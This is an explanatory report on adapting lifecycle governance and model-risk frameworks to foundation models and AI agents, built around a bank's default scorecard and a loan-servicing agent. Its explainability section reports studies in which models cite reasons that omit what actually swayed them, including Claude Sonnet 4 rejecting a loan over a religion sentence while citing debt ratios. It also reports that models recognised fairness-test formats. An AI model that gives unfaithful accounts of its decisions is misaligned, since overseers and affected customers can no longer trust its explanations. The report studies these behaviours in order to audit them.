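# Governing foundation models and AI agents with lifecycle frameworks built for predictive machine learning

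## The lifecycle that governance frameworks assume, and how foundation models and agents are made

A lifecycle framework governs AI by assigning duties to each stage of a system's life, typically planning, data, building, deployment, monitoring and retirement. Standards bodies, governments and bank supervisors wrote most of the well-known ones with predictive models in mind. A predictive model estimates one defined quantity or class, such as the chance that a borrower defaults. The organisation that wants the estimate can usually plan the model, gather the data, train the model and monitor it in use. Each stage produces something a reviewer can inspect, such as a list of input variables or a test result.

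Foundation models (the near-equivalent term in EU law is "general-purpose AI model") are made differently. One firm trains the model on broad data, and other firms adapt it to many tasks. Some of those firms connect it to software tools to make an agent, a system in which a model plans and takes several steps using tools that can change things outside the system. A bank that builds on such a model did not choose the training data and has probably never seen it. The bank therefore cannot apply some of the controls in a lifecycle framework (the checks, decisions and restrictions the framework requires to reduce a risk), because they apply to things the bank does not have. People who accept this diagnosis disagree about the remedy. Some would add controls to the existing stages, some would write separate rules, and others would divide the duties between firms or govern what an agent does while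 it runs.

### Where the stages came from

The stage model is older than AI governance. In late 1996 the carmaker Daimler-Benz, the software firm ISL (later part of SPSS) and the computer company NCR began work on a standard process for data mining, the search for useful patterns in business records. Practitioners were learning by trial and error, and suppliers struggled to convince customers that the field was mature. The three companies and a Dutch insurer, OHRA, produced CRISP-DM, the Cross-Industry Standard Process for Data Mining, with funding from the European Commission.

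*CRISP-DM 1.0* (Chapman, Clinton and colleagues, 2000) divides a project into six phases. In business understanding, the analyst finds out what the client wants, turns it into a technical goal and writes down what would count as success. For example, a client may want to sell more from a catalogue to existing customers, and the technical goal is then to predict how many widgets a customer will buy, given three years of purchases, some demographic facts and the price. In data understanding, the team collects records and looks for gaps and errors. In data preparation, it decides which rows and columns to use and records why. In modelling, it builds the model and holds back part of the data for testing. In evaluation, it checks whether the model serves the original business goal and used only the attributes it was allowed to. In deployment, the team puts the model into use and plans how to monitor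 it.

The same guide repeats a rule of thumb that data preparation takes 50 to 70 percent of a project's time and effort, and modelling only 10 to 20 percent. Most of the work, and most of what a reviewer could later examine, was therefore in preparing data that the organisation had chosen for the project.

Chapman and colleagues call the sequence of phases "not rigid" and expect teams to move back and forth between them constantly, although critics sometimes treat lifecycles as strictly linear. Chintakunta, Nascimento and Guimaraes (2025) note in *Large Language Models in the Data Science Lifecycle* that data science has no universally accepted lifecycle, but that the various lifecycles share recurring stages of data work and model work.

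The stages entered public policy largely through the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries. Its framework for classifying AI systems (OECD, 2022) uses six phases that the OECD first set out in 2019, and matches them to the people who carry them out, such as data collectors, modellers, system integrators and operators. The OECD meant the framework to help describe systems, and left corporate governance and compliance measures to other work. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) nonetheless adapted the OECD's lifecycle for its *AI Risk Management Framework*, voluntary guidance that it published in 2023 and is now revising. NIST's main change was to emphasise testing and validation at every stage.

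Two international standards also cover the AI lifecycle. ISO/IEC 22989 (2022) defines vocabulary and includes a lifecycle, and ISO/IEC 5338 (2023) describes the processes in that lifecycle. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (Alenezi, 2026) groups ISO/IEC 5338 with the older international lifecycle standards for software and systems.

In 2011, two American bank supervisors, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, issued SR 11-7, guidance on model risk management, the practice of inventorying, validating, monitoring and governing models. Regulators replaced it in 2026, but by then banks had spent fifteen years building departments around it. The agencies wrote the 2011 guidance for quantitative methods that turn input data into quantitative estimates. It has three components instead of a timeline. The best known is validation, which means independently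 checking that a model is sound and fit for its stated use.

| Framework | Stages or components |
|---|---|
| CRISP-DM, by Chapman and colleagues | Business understanding; data understanding; data preparation; modelling; evaluation; deployment |
| OECD classification framework | Planning and design; data collection and processing; model building and use; verification and validation; deployment; operation and monitoring (retirement can come at any point in the last phase) |
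| ISO/IEC 22989 | Inception; design and development; verification and validation; deployment; operation and monitoring; continuous validation; re-evaluation; retirement |
| ISO/IEC 5338 | The stages of ISO/IEC 22989, with technical and management processes mapped onto them |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Plan and design; collect and process data; build and use model; verify and validate; deploy and use; operate and monitor |
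| SR 11-7 | Development, implementation and use; validation; governance, policies and controls |

### What the frameworks take for granted

The schemes share an order of stages and assumptions about who makes a model and why, though some depend on those assumptions less than their critics acknowledge.

CRISP-DM, NIST and SR 11-7 all assume that some organisation can see each stage of the lifecycle, or can demand evidence about it from a supplier who built the product for a known use. They do not assume that one organisation does everything itself. CRISP-DM assumes a project team working for a client, and expects the client to carry out deployment in many cases. NIST gives "all AI actors" joint responsibility for judging whether AI suits a given purpose, and includes legal issues with third-party software, hardware and data among the matters an organisation has to govern. SR 11-7 told banks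 to validate models they had bought from vendors.

A settled purpose matters more. Chapman and colleagues warn that skipping the first step leads to "producing the right answers to the wrong questions", and under SR 11-7 model development likewise began with a clear statement of purpose. The team uses the purpose to decide which data are relevant, and the validator uses it to decide what the model has to be good at.

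The OECD encountered this dependence when it tested its own framework by asking volunteers to classify real systems. The 151 complete responses showed more agreement about specific applications, such as a credit-scoring system, than about general ones, such as a voice assistant. The OECD concluded that the framework suits specific applications better than generic systems. Between 7 and 51 people classified each system, so the individual scores deserve little weight, but the experts' treatment of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, is consistent with that conclusion. They could not complete the form for the model itself, so they picked one use, creative writing, and in effect classified a single product that somebody might build with GPT-3. On that basis they answered "no" when asked whether a disruption would affect essential services, but they noted that an application giving medical advice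 would need different treatment.

Once a predictive model's purpose is fixed, its developers choose data to suit that purpose. The model's inputs are features, which are variables that someone deliberately chose. The OECD asks whether a dataset is fit for purpose, and warns of misalignment when an organisation gathers data for one purpose and uses them for another. That standard is hard to apply to a foundation model's training data, because the developer gathers them for no particular purpose.

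The frameworks also treat the model as fixed between reviews, though to varying degrees. SR 11-7 had banks review each model at least once a year, which makes sense if the model doesn't change between reviews. ISO/IEC 22989 provides for continuous validation, and the OECD's questionnaire includes a question about whether a model evolves in use. Even a frozen model can get worse as conditions diverge from those reflected in its training data. This is one form of drift, a change over time in inputs, in model behaviour or in the relation between inputs and outcomes, which monitoring is meant to detect. The frameworks generally assume that a reviewer approves an identifiable version and that the organisation using the model controls when the next version arrives.

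The last assumption is that risk begins at release. The OECD separates AI "in the lab", before deployment, from AI "in the field". The lab covers data, model and task, while the people a system affects and its economic setting enter only in the field. Work in the lab still counts as risk management, and NIST wants it to start at planning. But on this view, the purpose of that early work is to prevent harm to users and the public after the system is deployed.

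### Which stages governance documents connect with risk

The MIT AI Risk Initiative sorted laws, standards and other governance documents by the six OECD lifecycle stages and found that they mention risks most often at "Deploy" and "Operate and Monitor", and less often at "Collect and Process Data". A few risks appear at all six stages, including security vulnerabilities, lack of robustness, loss of privacy and lack of transparency. Risks specific to the most advanced AI tend to appear at few stages or get little coverage. The researchers call the focus on later stages a "post-hoc framing" and recommend more attention to risk at the data stage.

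*Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes how researchers used a language model to classify documents from AGORA, an archive CSET keeps. They first compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents, then chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 and had it classify more than 950. By April 2026, they had passed 1,000 documents and had started coding for lifecycle stages as well.

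Six documents is a small basis for choosing a classifier. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *MIT AI Governance Map* describes a systematic validation study as still under way. Its *AI Governance Map* adds that the documents are mostly American, federal and in English, and that the language model tends to credit a document with coverage whenever it contains governance-related wording. *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, learnbydoingwithsteven's newsletter summary of the April update, reports that the classifier has trouble separating deployment from operation and monitoring, and that it assigns stages too freely. Confusing the two late stages has little effect on the lifecycle result, since both are being contrasted with data collection. Assigning stages too freely would tend to shrink the differences between stages, unless the classifier did it more for late stages than for early ones, which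 remains possible.

A count of mentions is also a crude measure. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) used the same project's coding of 684 proposed and enacted US federal documents. The coding grades each document's coverage of a risk as no mention, a brief mention, or a description of governance measures with clear procedures. For nearly every risk, fewer than half of the documents that mentioned it reached the top grade. The documents rarely discussed some risks, including those from several AI agents interacting.

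The finding modestly supports the claim that American official texts concentrate on the later stages. It does not prove that regulators think risk starts at release. A document may mention a risk at deployment because that is when people would get hurt, while the duties it imposes fall earlier. The researchers also sorted every document by the OECD's stages, so they could not have discovered that some documents fit those stages badly.

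### How a foundation model becomes an agent

Pretraining comes first, and the model developer, the firm that trains and releases the model, does it. The developer collects an enormous body of text and code, often with images, and cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the model gets better at predicting each token from the ones before it. Formally, training reduces the sum, over the whole collection, of

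−log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})

where x_t is the token at position t and p is the probability the model assigned to it. The sum is small when the model gave high probability to the tokens that actually came next. No use for the model appears anywhere in the formula. Developers do filter and weight their data, sometimes heavily, but mostly for quality and breadth. There is no column for income or missed payments.

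A pretrained model continues text rather than answering questions or following instructions, so the developer trains it further in a step called post-training. Staff and contractors supply examples of good answers and judge which of two answers is better, and other models now do much of this work too. The developer also gives the model tasks with checkable results, such as code that must pass a test, and reinforces the attempts that succeed. Post-training produces much of the finished model's manner, along with its refusals and its skill with tools. The developer does train for particular purposes at this stage, but they are very general, such as being helpful, writing working code and declining certain requests.

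The developer then releases the model, either by keeping the weights on its own servers and charging other firms for access or by publishing the weights for anyone to download. Most of the remaining work falls to the downstream firm, meaning any firm that fine-tunes, integrates or deploys a model that someone else trained.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen dataset. Post-training is technically fine-tuning too, but the difference that matters for governance is who does it. A downstream firm, or a vendor working for it, might fine-tune a model on a few thousand past customer letters, using either downloaded weights or a service the developer sells. This changes the weights, so the firm's model differs somewhat from the one the developer tested.

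Many firms skip fine-tuning and rely on prompting, which doesn't change the model's weights. The firm writes standing instructions, and its software places them before whatever the user types. With retrieval, software also searches a collection of documents, such as company policies, and adds the relevant passages to the model's input. If someone edits a policy, the model's answers may change the same day, without any training. Alenezi observes that engineers working on such systems often revise a prompt, a retrieval collection or the plan that links an agent's steps, and treats all of these as parts of the system that need version control. Several groups have revised the lifecycle for language models around such parts.

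A foundation model and the software around it become an agent when the model can use tools. During post-training, the developer trains the model to produce requests in a set format, for example to look up account 4471. The downstream firm decides which tools are available and what data and systems each can access. Its software carries out each request, adds the result to the model's input and runs the model again, until the model produces a final answer or the software stops the loop. This division of labour varies, since some model developers sell finished agents, and a large bank may download a model's weights and do nearly all the work after post-training itself.

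### A bank with two systems

Suppose a bank runs a scorecard and an agent. The scorecard estimates the probability that a loan applicant will default within a year. The bank's analysts chose about twenty features, such as income, existing debt and missed payments, and fitted the model to the bank's own past loans. The formula is an ordinary logistic regression:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b_0 + b_1x_1 + … + b_nx_n))

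Each x is a feature and each b is a weight, and a validator can go through them one at a time and ask why a given weight is so large. The output is a single number, which the bank can compare a year later with who defaulted. This model resembles the credit-scoring system that the OECD used as an example, which has low autonomy and uses structured data of small or medium scale.

The agent deals with people who already have loans. A customer writes that she has lost her job and cannot make the next payment. The agent looks up her account, retrieves the bank's hardship policy, works out a reduced payment plan, changes the repayment schedule and sends her a confirmation. The bank rents the underlying model, which stays on the developer's servers. The bank's staff wrote the instructions, assembled the policy documents and set the tool permissions.

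Alenezi makes the contrast exact by defining a system's configuration as a tuple (k, d, f, θ, p, e): code, a snapshot of data, feature definitions, model weights, prompts and orchestration, and the runtime environment. (Here p does not denote a probability, as it did above.) Observable behaviour depends on the whole tuple, so anyone who wants to reproduce a system's past behaviour must specify every part.

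| Part of the configuration | Default-prediction scorecard | Loan-servicing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Code (k) | The bank's scoring program | The bank's software for the loop and the tools, plus the developer's own code |
| Data snapshot (d) | The bank's past loans and repayments | The developer's training data, which the bank has not seen |
| Feature definitions (f) | About twenty variables, with reasons on file | None in the usual sense; the input is free text and retrieved documents |
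| Weights (θ) | About twenty numbers on the bank's systems | Billions of numbers on the developer's servers |
| Prompts and orchestration (p) | None | The bank's instructions, policy documents and tool permissions |
| Environment (e) | The bank's servers | Partly the bank's servers, partly the developer's |

The bank has every part of the scorecard that exists, but for the agent it fully controls only one row, which the older frameworks had no reason to mention. The bank can also make the scorecard one of the agent's tools. The agent, which lacks complete documentation, then decides what to do with a number from a fully documented model.

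## Planning, data and feature controls when another firm trained the model

Before the bank launched its scorecard, a reviewer could check the model's stated purpose, the definition of default, the loan data, the choice of features and whether any feature stood in for a protected trait such as race. The reviewer would also judge conceptual soundness, meaning whether the method and its assumptions suited the job. For the loan-servicing agent, some of these controls have nothing left to check. Others apply to things that the model developer has and the bank doesn't. Some apply to things the bank still has but must measure differently, and a few carry over unchanged.

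| Early control | What the reviewer inspects in the scorecard | What the bank can inspect in the agent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose statement | One approved use | The tasks, data and actions the bank permits | Measured differently |
| Target definition | The bank's definition of default | No target variable, only a standard for judging answers | Object gone |
| Training-data checks | Past loans and repayments | What the developer chooses to disclose | Object with another firm |
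| Customer-record checks | Balances, payments and dates | The same records | Nothing changes |
| Feature selection | About twenty variables | Free text, documents and tools, with no feature list | Object gone |
| Proxy screening | The link between each feature and a protected trait | Changes in behaviour when a personal attribute changes | Measured differently |
| Conceptual soundness review | Method, assumptions and weights | The bank's own design choices, and published work on the model | Part measured differently, part with another firm |

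### Purpose and target

The scorecard's purpose can be stated in one sentence, and so can the agent's, which is to arrange help for borrowers in difficulty. But stating the agent's purpose restricts the agent very little, because the underlying model can do many other things. *Model Risk Management for Generative AI In Financial Institutions* (Bhattacharyya, Yu and colleagues, 2025), written by seven Wells Fargo employees, treats this as a separate risk. It recommends software that restricts the model to its approved task, and records of how people use it. *Recursive Governance* (Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) identifies another gap, which is that anyone who edits the agent's instructions can change its purpose without triggering the bank's procedure for model changes.

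In November 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), one of the two agencies behind SR 11-7, issued a framework for its examiners on "super intelligence", the US government's new term for AI. The OCC (2026) defines an agent's purpose by the actions it may take. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank may document what the agent is and isn't for, who may invoke it, which data and systems it may access, what it may do there and when a person must step in. For the loan-servicing agent, the document might allow reduced payments for up to six months, forbid write-offs and require the agent to hand over to a person when a customer mentions bankruptcy.

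A reviewer can inspect such a list, and software can enforce much of it. But the list does not specify how the agent should behave within its limits, so an agent that offered every customer the least generous plan allowed would fully comply. The framework is also optional for banks, since it sets no enforceable requirements.

The target definition is harder to replace. The bank decided that "default" means, say, falling ninety days behind within a year, and a reviewer can dispute that choice. The agent has no equivalent, because the developer did not train the underlying model specifically for loan hardship. Instead, the bank can write a standard for judging the agent's answers. For systems that retrieve documents, Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggest scoring how many of an answer's statements the documents support, how well the answer fits the question and whether the software retrieved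 the right material. Because having people score everything is too expensive, Bhattacharyya and colleagues would use automated scoring and calibrate it against human judgments.

Scored answers are a weaker basis for testing the agent than loan defaults were for testing the scorecard. Borrowers default or repay regardless of what the bank's staff expected, while a score for an answer only records a person's or a model's judgment of it. The bank could track whether customers keep to their new payment plans, but that depends partly on the terms the agent offered.

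### Data the bank holds and data it has never seen

A reviewer checks whether the scorecard's data are representative by comparing past borrowers with current applicants. If people under 25 took out 4 percent of the past loans but submit 15 percent of today's applications, the data contain little evidence about a group the model will often score.

The bank cannot make this comparison for the agent's underlying model, and access to the developer's training data would not help much. Bhattacharyya and colleagues call it "virtually impossible" to test the integrity of data on that scale, or to curate them to control for bias. It is also unclear what population a general-purpose collection of text ought to represent. The developer could still answer narrower questions, such as which languages the data cover and what it filtered out, so the control still applies, but the developer would have to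 carry it out.

The proposed replacement checks the test data instead of the training data. Software converts each past customer message into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and groups messages with similar lists. The bank then draws test cases from every group, so that the sample includes rare kinds of request, such as one from a bereaved spouse. Bhattacharyya and colleagues recommend this where the bank has no labels that divide its customers naturally. The method can show that the tests cover the kinds of message the bank has already received. It cannot show gaps in the developer's data, and the groups may not correspond to customers' age or ethnicity.

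The bank does hold some of the material that shapes the agent's answers. Staff can check whether the hardship policy in the retrieval store is current. If the bank fine-tunes the model, they can also review the quality and coverage of the examples. Morrison Foerster notes that the OCC's view of data governance also covers data the system creates, including logs, outputs and user feedback.

The bank can check customer records with its existing methods. A wrong balance affects the agent's output much as it would affect the scorecard's, and the bank can trace and correct it in the same way. If the scorecard becomes one of the agent's tools, all of its own controls still apply. The OCC applies its April 2026 model risk guidance to non-generative, non-agentic models like the scorecard, and aims the November framework mainly at generative or agentic models.

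### Feature selection when the input is free text

Suppose the scorecard's fourth feature is a number for the applicant's postcode area. The formula adds b_4x_4 to the other terms, so deleting the column removes that term, and the analysts then refit the remaining weights. Two applicants with the same remaining features now get the same score wherever they live. This follows from the formula, so the bank doesn't need to test it, even for new applicants.

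The bank can also delete the postcode from the account record that the agent reads. But a customer may write that she lost her job when the cannery closed and can't afford the ferry to the mainland to look for another. There may be only a few places that fit this description, so the agent could still infer roughly where she lives.

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gave an early demonstration that language models can infer personal details from indirect clues. GPT-4 inferred that a commenter came from Melbourne because they mentioned getting stuck at an intersection "waiting for a hook turn", an unusual manoeuvre that drivers make there. The study then tested whether nine models could infer eight attributes, including location, age, sex and income, from the comments of 520 real Reddit profiles. The models' first guesses were right up to 85 percent of the time. Commercial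 anonymising tools did not prevent this, because they left in regional phrases and other indirect clues.

There are two reasons to discount the 85 percent figure somewhat. The researchers worked out the correct answers by reading the profiles themselves, so they tested only attributes that a person could infer. They also took the comments from forums where people tend to reveal such things, and a letter to a bank may give away less. On the other hand, the study tested 2023 models. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, have since built an agent with internet access that can identify users of the forum Hacker News from pseudonymous profiles and conversations.

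A model that can infer a trait does not necessarily act on it. *Beyond the Name* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) used 20 résumés in 31 versions each, which differed only in a final section on things like community work and interests. Nine open-weight models had to pick the applicant's background from five options or decline to answer. They picked the intended background 76 percent of the time overall and every time when the cues were explicit. With the faintest cues, the rate ranged from 9 to 69 percent across models. Yet when the models scored the same résumés for a job, any common effect of background was below 0.13 points out of 100.

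Leakage also varies by trait. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) reports that in German résumés written by language models, gender remained easy to recover after anonymising and gender-neutral rewording, while ethnicity left only weak traces.

Proxy screening runs into the same difficulty. For the scorecard, a reviewer tests how well each feature predicts a protected trait, alone or with others, and then decides whether it improves the default estimate enough to keep. The reviewer can't do this with free text because it has no columns to test. *MortarBench* (2026), a benchmark for mortgage agents, shows what a reviewer could miss. Its developers added deposits to bank statements, varied the sender's name and asked seven models to pick out deposits that could be of foreign origin. The models flagged 15.7 percent of transfers from English names and far more of those from non-English names.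 The question somewhat encouraged guessing from names, but lenders do look into where deposits come from, and no feature list would have included the sender's surname. The bank can still find out whether decisions depend on a protected trait, but only by measuring the agent's behaviour.

### Limits on inputs, paired tests and tool lists

Controlling what reaches the model is the closest equivalent to deleting a column. The bank's software can remove names and addresses from account records before adding the records to a prompt, and staff can keep customers' files out of the retrieval store. Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggest using pattern-matching to catch personal data with a fixed format, such as card numbers and email addresses, and ready-made prompts to limit what users can request. A reviewer can then check the logs to confirm that a given field was never in the model's input.

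The logs cannot show that the remaining text reveals nothing. Chen and Xiao observe that software can delete a field by rule, but removing clues spread across several sentences requires cutting the whole passage. In a hardship request, that passage may explain why the customer can't pay, which the agent needs to know. Deleting fields does not remove dialect either. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) briefly reviews earlier audits, citing evidence that models make covertly racist decisions from dialect alone.

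Paired tests measure behaviour directly. The tester changes one personal attribute in an application and compares the two decisions. Suppose a bank runs 2,500 pairs that differ only in the applicant's sex. In 100 of them the model approves only the woman, and in 50 only the man. The gap in approval rates is (100 − 50) / 2,500, or 2 percentage points. Random variation should tip about as many pairs one way as the other. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, therefore computes

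(100 − 50)² / (100 + 50) ≈ 16.7

which is well above 3.84, the usual cut-off for statistical significance.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, ran tests of this kind on seven models from 2025, using 2,500 synthetic loan applications. Five of the models favoured women, by 1.5 to 2.8 points. Two favoured applications in a formal tone, by 3.3 and 4.4 points. This should concern a bank whose customers write in distress, since they may write less formally.

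Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found much less. They sent 40,726 requests to five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, using hiring, lending and medical cases that differed only in the applicant's name. None of their 36 planned comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. The newer models may be fairer, but the tests also differed. Arcuschin and colleagues changed pronouns and added sentences as well as swapping names, and Vohra and Ravikiran used only 12 basic profiles for each field. Their test of loan applicant rankings was too imprecise to rule out a penalty as large as one reported in an earlier study.

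The format of a test can produce a result by itself. When Chen and Xiao made models choose between two résumés, minority applicants appeared to be selected at 0.39 times the rate of Anglo applicants. The gap disappeared once the models could declare a tie. Vohra and Ravikiran found that the advantage of being listed first was about as large as any demographic effect they measured. The models they tested also nearly always identified an open side-by-side comparison as a fairness test. These models declared a tie in every such comparison, but they also did so when candidates differed only in a hobby, so the ties may reflect the otherwise identical applications. A bank testing its agent would do better to show it one customer at a time.

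The choice of cue matters even more. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) signalled race through names, dialect, earlier conversations and explicit labels in 14.8 million requests for health, salary and legal advice. They recorded how each cue shifted the model's answers from those it gave without a cue. The shifts from different lists of Black-associated names correlated at about 0.99, but those from dialect correlated with those from the other cues at only about 0.49. In some cases, a model appeared to favour Black users under one cue and do the reverse under another. A bank that tests for bias by swapping names therefore learns how the model responds to names, but not how it responds to the other ways customers reveal their race.

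A pass also applies only to the model and prompt that the bank tested. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested 14 models, each on 24,024 pairs of résumés, and reports that the direction of racial bias reversed between model generations. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) studied 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications and found no racial gap in approvals. Inside the model, though, the difference between Black-associated and White-associated names grew from layer to layer. Adding a multiple of the average difference back into some layers while the model was running reversed nearly all the decisions.

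The experiment multiplied the difference by as much as 40, so it shows that the information can drive a decision, but not that it ever does so in an ordinary application. Of more practical concern, a second language model that rewrote the prompt by trial and error introduced bias against applicants with Black-associated names, even without a request for biased outcomes. A bank that rents its model can repeat this prompt test but not the internal experiment, which requires access to the model's weights.

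Most of these experiments end in a single decision or score. The loan-servicing agent produces a payment plan, a message and a series of tool calls, so the bank has to decide what to compare, perhaps the months of relief or how often the agent hands a case to a person. The bank could easily miss a gap in anything it doesn't compare.

Tool lists bring back some of the definiteness of a feature list. If none of the agent's tools can fetch a customer's credit file, the agent cannot consult it. Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj would have banks register every tool and place it in one of four severity classes. An agent's tool score is then

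T = min(Σ w_s n_s, T_max)

where n_s is the number of registered tools in class s and w_s is the weight of that class. The cap prevents a long list of harmless tools from pushing an agent into a higher risk tier. The tools that look up accounts and retrieve policies would presumably sit in a lower class than the ones that change a repayment schedule or write to a customer.

The score counts the tools on the list, not the calls the agent makes while it runs. It cannot show which records the agent will open, what they will contain or how the agent will combine them. A tool that can query any table in the bank's database counts as one tool. Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj tested their wider scheme in a simulation of 17 agents. The simulation shows that the scheme's rules operate as designed, but not that its severity classes predict harm.

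### Conceptual soundness and explanations

Bhattacharyya and colleagues cover conceptual soundness item by item, following the structure of SR 11-7. The table compares their requirements for generative systems with the equivalent work on the scorecard.

| Item | Scorecard | Generative system |
|---|---|---|
| Literature review | Why logistic regression suits the task | Known strengths, weaknesses and social effects of the chosen foundation model |
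| Data quality | Accuracy and coverage of past loans | Leaks of personal data, sampling of test cases and quality of human labels |
| Specification | Features and form of the equation | Prompts, fine-tuning choices, output settings and limits on input length |
| Explainability | Sign and size of each weight | The source of each statement in an answer, and tests of behaviour |
| Fairness | Proxy screening and approval rates by group | Filters on outputs, comparisons between groups and benchmark datasets |
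| Benchmarking | A rival model | A simpler method, or a different model or prompt |

Specification still works best, because the bank made those choices and can defend them. The bank has to rely more on the literature review than it used to. A reviewer can test the scorecard's assumptions on the bank's own loans, but published work on a foundation model describes other people's tests, possibly of an earlier version. Benchmarking is still useful, and may be more so, because if a program that copies out key sentences does the job, the bank doesn't need a model that writes new ones.

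The review by Bhattacharyya and colleagues concentrates on systems that summarise, retrieve and draft, which limits its use for the loan-servicing agent. One of its controls keeps a model's output out of automated workflows until a qualified person has reviewed it, but the agent changes repayment schedules itself. The bank would have to give up that autonomy to adopt all the review's controls, or find another safeguard to replace the human reviewer.

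Explainability is weakened most. In the scorecard, a feature contributes b_j(x_j − m_j) to the log-odds of default, where b_j is the feature's weight, x_j is the applicant's value and m_j is the average value. If missed payments have a weight of 0.4 and an applicant has missed three, against an average of 0.5, they add 0.4 × (3 − 0.5) = 1.0. The contributions add up exactly to the difference in log-odds between this applicant and an average one. SHAP, a feature-attribution method, gives the same contributions for this model if it treats the features as independent. LIME, another feature-attribution method, fits a simple model around a single prediction.

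Both methods can run on a language model, but the inputs are now tokens. Exact SHAP values require trying every combination of inputs, about a million for twenty features and far too many for a page of text, so analysts have to approximate. Removing a token can also change what the text means, as removing "not" from "I cannot pay" does. The output is a letter or a tool call, so someone must first choose a number to explain. Even then, the bank may learn only that a single word had a slight effect. Bhattacharyya and colleagues prefer to trace each statement in an answer to its source, which helps with individual cases. They regard explaining a model's behaviour in general as unsolved.

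An agent can explain its decisions fluently and still leave out factors that influenced them. Arcuschin and colleagues looked for attributes that shifted a model's decisions significantly but that the model cited as a reason in no more than 30 percent of the cases where its decision flipped. They found such attributes in all seven models, though an uncited influence is not necessarily unfair. The method has weaknesses. A language model judged whether an explanation cited the attribute, and it agreed with human judges 84 percent of the time. Other language models wrote the altered applications, and some edits may have changed more than the intended attribute, although the researchers discarded 42 percent of candidate attributes for that reason.

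A model can mention an attribute without reporting how it influenced the decision. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned race far more often than the other models, and in loan cases it would note demographic details and then call them irrelevant. The researchers counted these dismissals as mentions, so their method could not show whether the details had still affected the decisions.

The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 one pair of loan applications that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion, and it rejected one and approved the other. It did not give religion as a reason for either decision. It explained the rejection by calling the applicant's debt-to-income ratio an insurmountable problem, and the approval by saying that good credit outweighed the same ratio. A loan officer would ordinarily see only one of these explanations, and either would have looked reasonable.

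## Champion models, validation and drift monitoring when the model is rented

After approving the scorecard's data and features, the bank still has to check that its estimates are accurate. It tests them on loans that its analysts did not use to build the scorecard, and keeps testing them while the scorecard is in service. It can do this because it owns the formula, learns within a year who defaulted and can refit the weights whenever it wants. The bank cannot retrain the loan-servicing agent's model, and the developer decides how long each version stays available.

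### How the bank tests and monitors the scorecard

In holdout validation, analysts fit the scorecard on most of the past loans, perhaps 80 percent, and use it to score the rest. Good results on those remaining loans cannot come from memorising them. A validator checks that borrowers who defaulted generally received higher estimates than those who repaid, and that the estimates match actual default rates. The second check has to cover groups of borrowers as well as the whole portfolio. *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation* (Ahmadi Achachlouei, 2026) describes a synthetic scorecard whose developer calls its calibration acceptable, although 45 borrowers in one segment defaulted when only 20 were expected to.

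Champion–challenger testing compares the model in use, the champion, with a rival on the same task. Suppose a bank's analysts build a challenger with two extra features. The bank scores every applicant with both models but uses only the champion's score to make decisions. A year later, it compares both sets of estimates with the actual defaults and replaces the champion only if the challenger predicted them more accurately. An old weakness of this method is that the bank never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have defaulted.

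A year is a long time to wait, so banks also watch for changes in who is applying. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) covers the measures they use. The best known is the population stability index:

PSI = Σ (a_i − e_i) ln(a_i / e_i)

Here e_i is the share of applicants the bank expects in score band i, usually the share when it built the model, and a_i is the current share. Suppose the bank set four bands with a quarter of applicants in each, and applicants have since become riskier.

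| Score band | Expected share | Actual share | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (riskiest) | 25% | 40% | 0.15 × ln 1.6 = 0.071 |
| 2 | 25% | 30% | 0.05 × ln 1.2 = 0.009 |
| 3 | 25% | 20% | −0.05 × ln 0.8 = 0.011 |
| 4 (safest) | 25% | 10% | −0.15 × ln 0.4 = 0.137 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.228 |

No contribution can be negative, so movements in opposite directions do not cancel out. By a common rule of thumb, values below 0.1 are stable and values above 0.25 indicate a large shift. At about 0.23, the bank would normally investigate.

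The index only detects changes in the scores. *A critical review* gives the example of a scorecard for debt collection, which may look stable while inflation or higher interest rates make borrowers less able to pay. Banks therefore also set retraining triggers based on outcomes, such as defaults exceeding predictions by a fifth for two quarters in a row. When a trigger is met, analysts refit the model on recent loans and enter it in the next comparison as a challenger.

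### Why these methods do not transfer directly

The population stability index needs fixed bands, but a customer's message has no score to sort into them. The bank could instead group messages by meaning and compute the index from the share in each group. A high value would show that customers were writing about different things than before. The index would not detect a change in the agent, which may answer the same messages differently after an update.

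*RADE* (2026) proposes a statistic that does measure the agent's behaviour, namely the share of requests for which two successive versions choose different outcomes:

D = Pr[g_t(x) ≠ g_{t+1}(x)]

Here g_t(x) is the outcome that version t chooses for request x, such as answering, declining or passing the case to a person. If an update changes the outcome for 40 of 500 requests, D is 0.08. D does not measure whether the new outcomes are better, and it misses a change in the size of a payment plan if both versions offer one. It also needs a baseline, because a model may treat the same request differently without any update. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites rates of 2.8 and 7.0 percent at which the same version of a GPT model disagreed with itself in a 2023 study. At the higher rate, a D of 0.08 would be very weak evidence that the update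 had changed the model's behavior.

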